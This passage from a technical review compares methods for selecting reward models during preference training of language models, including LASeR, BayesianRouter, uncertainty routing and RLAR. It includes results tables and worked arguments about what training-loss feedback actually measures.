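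Combining the two sources this way is flawed because they may be on different scales. The vectors E_n are learned with a loss that depends only on differences between models, so the overall level of their scores is arbitrary, while the feedback always lies between 0 and 1. If a model's initial estimate is 3, the estimate falls with every use, even if the feedback is perfect.

The feedback is again based on the DPO loss. For each pair, it is the batch's average loss minus the pair's own loss, rescaled as in LASeR.

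Wu and Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with each method. The first two columns show win rates against the starting model, on general requests and on harder ones. The other two show accuracies.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice for each pair | 58.4% | 61.2% | 73.5% | 56.1% |
| LASeR | 60.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% | 56.4% |
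| Majority vote | 60.8% | 63.4% | 74.2% | 56.7% |
| Ensemble weighted by agreement | 61.7% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 56.4% |
| Best single model in hindsight | 61.9% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 57.0% |
| BayesianRouter, loss feedback only | 61.0% | 63.2% | 74.4% | 56.6% |
| BayesianRouter, human labels only | 61.6% | 64.4% | 74.7% | 56.9% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 57.4% |

In the ensemble weighted by agreement, a pair counts for less when the models disagree about it. LASeR did worse than the best single model on every test, and worse than both ensembles on every test except for a tie on MMLU. This is nearly the reverse of what Nguyen and colleagues found. However, LASeR was at a disadvantage because its bandit had much less time to learn. Wu and Lu trained for one pass through the prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues trained for ten rounds.

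BayesianRouter came first on all four tests, though some of its leads are small. On AlpacaEval-2, it beat the best single model by 11 prompts out of 805, and Wu and Lu do not report how much the results vary across seeds. Its first place on all four tests is still more convincing than any one of the margins.

### What the training loss measures

LASeR and BayesianRouter treat a low DPO loss as a sign of a good reward model. But at the start of a round, when the policy still equals the reference model, the loss is 0.69 for any label, right or wrong. The loss falls as the policy learns the labels, so a low loss shows that the labels are easy to learn or agree with what the policy has already learned.

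Nguyen and colleagues argue that a reward model with informative, consistent rankings produces a lower loss. As evidence, they show on RewardBench that the policy already tends to give the better answer in a pair a slightly higher probability. But DPO measures probabilities relative to the reference model, so a tendency that both models share cancels out. The tendency affects the loss only through the extra term for reasoning tasks, which is lower when the preferred answer is already likely.

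Three imaginary reward models show what this feedback can and cannot detect.

A reward model that labels at random gives the policy no pattern to learn, so what the policy learns from one batch doesn't help with the next. If the policy has learned a margin of 0.5 from other models' labels, random labels produce a loss of 0.47 half the time and 0.97 the other half. The average is 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 it would get with no margin, so the feedback correctly lowers the reward model's score. The irrelevant metrics in LASeR's noise test may have acted rather like random labels.

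A second, inverted model always prefers the worse answer. Its labels are as predictable as a perfect model's, so a policy trained on them alone can reach the same low loss. If the selector mixes the two, with the perfect model labeling a share p of the pairs and the inverted model labeling the rest, then with enough data the policy learns the margin m at which σ(m) = p. The average loss is then −log p on the perfect model's labels and −log(1 − p) on the inverted model's.

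| Share of pairs that the perfect model labels | Loss on the perfect model's labels | Loss on the inverted model's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The feedback favours whichever model has labelled more pairs, and the selector then uses that model even more. An unlucky start could therefore lead the selector to settle on the inverted model. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes a similar effect in ordinary DPO when the data contains conflicting preferences. Margins grew for pairs labelled with the majority's preference, while margins for pairs labelled with the minority's stayed negative and fell further.

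In a pool with several decent models, an inverted one would be in the minority and get poor feedback. Loss feedback then works like a slow majority vote, because a model scores better when its labels match those the policy has already learned. An error that most of the models share will therefore look like a good label.

The third model scores each answer by the policy's own probability for it, so the policy can fit all of this model's labels by becoming more confident. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability starts 20 points above the rejected one's, and every answer's log-probability is then multiplied by 1.25 (ignoring the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one). At β = 0.1, the margin becomes 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.47. The same change lowers the loss on every other pair that this model labels. The extra term for reasoning tasks also favours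 this model, because its preferred answers tend to be ones to which the policy already assigns high probability. The model may therefore get better feedback than an accurate one, even though its labels only reinforce the policy's existing preferences.

This third case is plausible because LASeR's reward models also score answers by log-probability, and one that closely resembled the policy would give nearly these labels. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the bandit could spuriously favour a reward model built on the same model as the policy.

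LASeR's feedback on a reward model also depends on when the selector uses it. The loss falls during each round, so a reward model used late in a round gets better feedback than it would have gotten earlier. BayesianRouter avoids this by comparing each pair with others in the same batch.

Nguyen and colleagues addressed such doubts directly in one experiment. They replaced the loss feedback with the true accuracy of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, taken from the answer key. Average accuracy fell to 73.9%, compared with 76.3% for loss feedback.

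Accuracy feedback did worse than using the models in turn, which is hard to explain. On MMLU, it left the policy at 65.5%, slightly below where it started. Information about which labels are right should not make a selector worse than no information, so the problem probably lies in how the feedback worked. The feedback is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong. For a policy that is right 70% of the time, this would happen in 58% of random pairs if every question were equally hard, and more often in practice. The bandit would learn more slowly from such feedback, but it should still have found the better models eventually.

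Another possibility is that labels a policy can learn quickly improve it more than slightly more accurate ones, much as a reward model with widely spread scores can speed up reinforcement learning. That would favour loss feedback, but the comparison appears to rest on a single run, with no record of which reward models each version chose. It shows that the loss is a workable signal for choosing among four reasonable models, but it doesn't show that the loss would expose a consistent error.

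### How accurately the selectors label

Wu and Lu also measured each method's labelling accuracy in their replay of 2,939 pairs with known labels.

| Method | Pairs labelled correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 84.5% |
| LASeR | 85.5% |
| Majority vote | 85.6% |
| BayesianRouter, loss feedback only | 85.7% |
| Best single model | 87.7% |
| BayesianRouter, human labels only | 87.9% |
| BayesianRouter | 88.2% |

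Loss feedback alone improved on random choice by 1.2 points, or 35 pairs, but was two points worse than using the best model every time. Nearly all of BayesianRouter's advantage comes from the human labels, since adding loss feedback to them corrected only nine more labels.

Even the full BayesianRouter judged only 17 more pairs correctly than the best single model. A perfect selector would have got every pair right, so the router closed about 5% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect score.

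The version of the router that relies on human labels alone did much better on familiar data. Wu and Lu tested it on new pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets it was trained on. It labelled 90.3% of them correctly, compared with 81.4% for the best single model and 83.2% for a majority vote, and closed nearly half of the gap to a perfect selector. On the replay pairs, which came from a different benchmark, it closed 2% of the gap. What the router learned about each model's strengths seems to transfer poorly to new kinds of prompt, which is a serious problem in iterative training, where the policy's answers keep changing.

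Wu and Lu also tried a more direct form of feedback. For each pair, they queried every reward model, computed the loss from its label, and set the feedback to 1 if the chosen model's loss was no higher than the average and to 0 otherwise. This raised labelling accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7% without human labels. Comparing the chosen model with two or three others picked at random would take less computation, and their version with a sample of three models reached 87.4%.

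Despite the improvement, the feedback still measures agreement with the policy, not correctness. A pair has only two possible labels, so for a given policy the models' losses take at most two values. The chosen model therefore gets a 1 if its label matches the policy's current ranking of the two answers, or if all the models agree. This is a cleaner measure than before because the difficulty of the pair no longer affects it. It worked here because most of the labels were right and the policy had learned from them. An inverted model that had labelled most of the data would score just as well. Selection was attractive because it required less computation, but querying every model for every pair removes that advantage.

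### Selectors that do not use the training loss

Some newer selectors judge reward models by other means.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, choose between only two judges, a fast reward model and the slower, more accurate DeepSeek-R1. The reward model reads both answers together and outputs a preference along with a measure of how far the pair lies from its training data:

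u = √( 1 + λ × φᵀ Σ φ )

Here φ describes the pair, Σ shrinks in directions the training data covers well, and λ is a scaling constant. The expression is close to LinUCB's bonus, but this method sends unfamiliar inputs to the stronger judge instead of prompting the selector to explore.

On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right on 87.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 9% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 89.2%, compared with 87.5% when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. When 43% of pairs were sent, the figures were 91.6% and 89.1%. The gains in training were smaller. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, was 28.1% with the reward model alone. It was 29.8% when the most uncertain 18% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1 and 28.5% when about the same share was chosen at random.

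This method chooses which pairs to send to the stronger judge before the policy trains on them, so it cannot confuse easily learned labels with correct ones. But because it measures how unfamiliar a pair is, it can miss errors on familiar pairs. If the reward model learned from its training data to prefer long answers, a pair with one long and one short answer will look familiar and will not be sent to the stronger judge.

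Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, use a language model to choose the reward model. It reads the prompt, the answers and descriptions of the available reward models, then picks the reward model most likely to be right. If none fits, it can download another or write a program to check the answer. They tested the selection step on its own with 50 reward models and about 400 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three bad ones.

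| Method | Prompts passed |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 78.4% |
| Best single model | 87.2% |
| Average of 2 models | 87.4% |
| Average of 10 models | 77.9% |
| Average of 50 models | 51.5% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 88.2% |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| Perfect choice | 93.5% |

GPT-5.1 closed about half of the gap between the best single reward model and a perfect choice for each prompt, far more than BayesianRouter did on a different set of pairs from the same benchmark. It passed 13 more prompts than the best single model, mostly in maths, factual accuracy and following precise instructions. GPT-5.1 could see the answers, so part of this gain may come from judging them itself.

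The collapse of the averages is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems. A prompt counted as passed only if the good answer received more than half of the probability after a softmax over the scores. Against three equally scored rivals, the good answer needs a lead of more than 1.1 points. An average of models with different scales can therefore rank the good answer first and still fail.

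RLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 37.8 to 41.7 in training on a mixture of maths, code, translation and chat, while using GPT-5 as the judge for every task raised it to 39.9. Choosing at random among the same reward tools did worse on almost every test, which suggests that the choice of tool mattered. However, much of RLAR's advantage over fixed reward models came from programs that check answers, and such programs can rarely check a chatbot's answers. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the selector relies on developers' descriptions of their own reward models, so someone could corrupt the training by publishing a bad model with a flattering description.

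### When choosing should beat averaging

How choosing one model compares with a majority vote depends on how much the models' strengths differ and how well the selector can recognise them. The table compares a majority vote of three reward models with always using the best one for each of three prompt types.

| Accuracy of the three models | Random choice | Majority vote | Best model for each type |
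| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each right on 95% of one type and 60% of the others, independent errors | 71.7% | 81.6% | 95% |
| Each right on 75% of every type, independent errors | 75% | 84.4% | 75% |
| Each right on 75% of every type, all wrong on the same 20% of pairs | 75% | 79.1% | 75% |

When the reward models are specialists, as in the first row, a selector that recognises the type of prompt is much more accurate than a majority vote. If it finds the specialist for only a share q of the prompts, its accuracy is 0.95q + 0.6(1 − q), which still exceeds that of the majority vote when q is above 62%. When the models are equally good at everything, choosing among them doesn't improve accuracy, and voting is better. The shared error in the third row limits both methods.

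If the reward models make independent errors, the best way to combine their votes is to give each model a weight of log( a / (1 − a) ), where a is its accuracy on that type of prompt. One model should decide alone only if its weight exceeds the sum of the others'. For example, a model with 95% accuracy has a weight of 2.9 and two models with 60% accuracy have weights of 0.4 each, so the first model should decide alone. If the best model has 80% accuracy and the other two have 70%, the weights are 1.39 and 0.85 each, so a weighted vote is more accurate than the best model alone.

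Real models' errors overlap, which makes choosing one model more attractive than this rule suggests. On the maths pairs in Wu and Lu's replay, the Skywork model was right 90% of the time and the other three 79–81%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote with ties settled at random would be right on about 92% of the pairs. The actual vote was right on 85.8%, clearly worse than Skywork alone. The router that relied on human labels was right on 86.8% of the same pairs, which means it often failed to pick Skywork.

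*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) finds a similar mixture of cases when judges evaluate models instead of training them. Its method uses a small labelled sample to identify which judges help across all examples, which help only on a recognisable subset, and which repeat the others. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs that includes deliberately misleading ones, different judges suited different subsets. Routing gave 73.3% accuracy with 3.5 judges per example, compared with 66.9% for combining all seven and 68.2% for the best single judge. On a large set of human chat preferences, the method stopped after one judge because adding others did not help.

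The best method that called every judge and learned how to combine them had lower prediction error than routing in nine of ten settings, though often only slightly. So choosing one judge for each prompt can beat a plain average or vote, but a developer who can run every judge and has trusted labels to set the weights will usually do at least as well by combining them.

Choosing between reward models also takes fewer of those labels when their accuracies differ more, which is when choosing is most useful. Distinguishing a model with 95% accuracy from one with 60%, at a difference of two standard errors, takes about ten labelled pairs for each model. Distinguishing 87.7% from 85.7% takes about 2,300 for each, if each model labels a separate sample.
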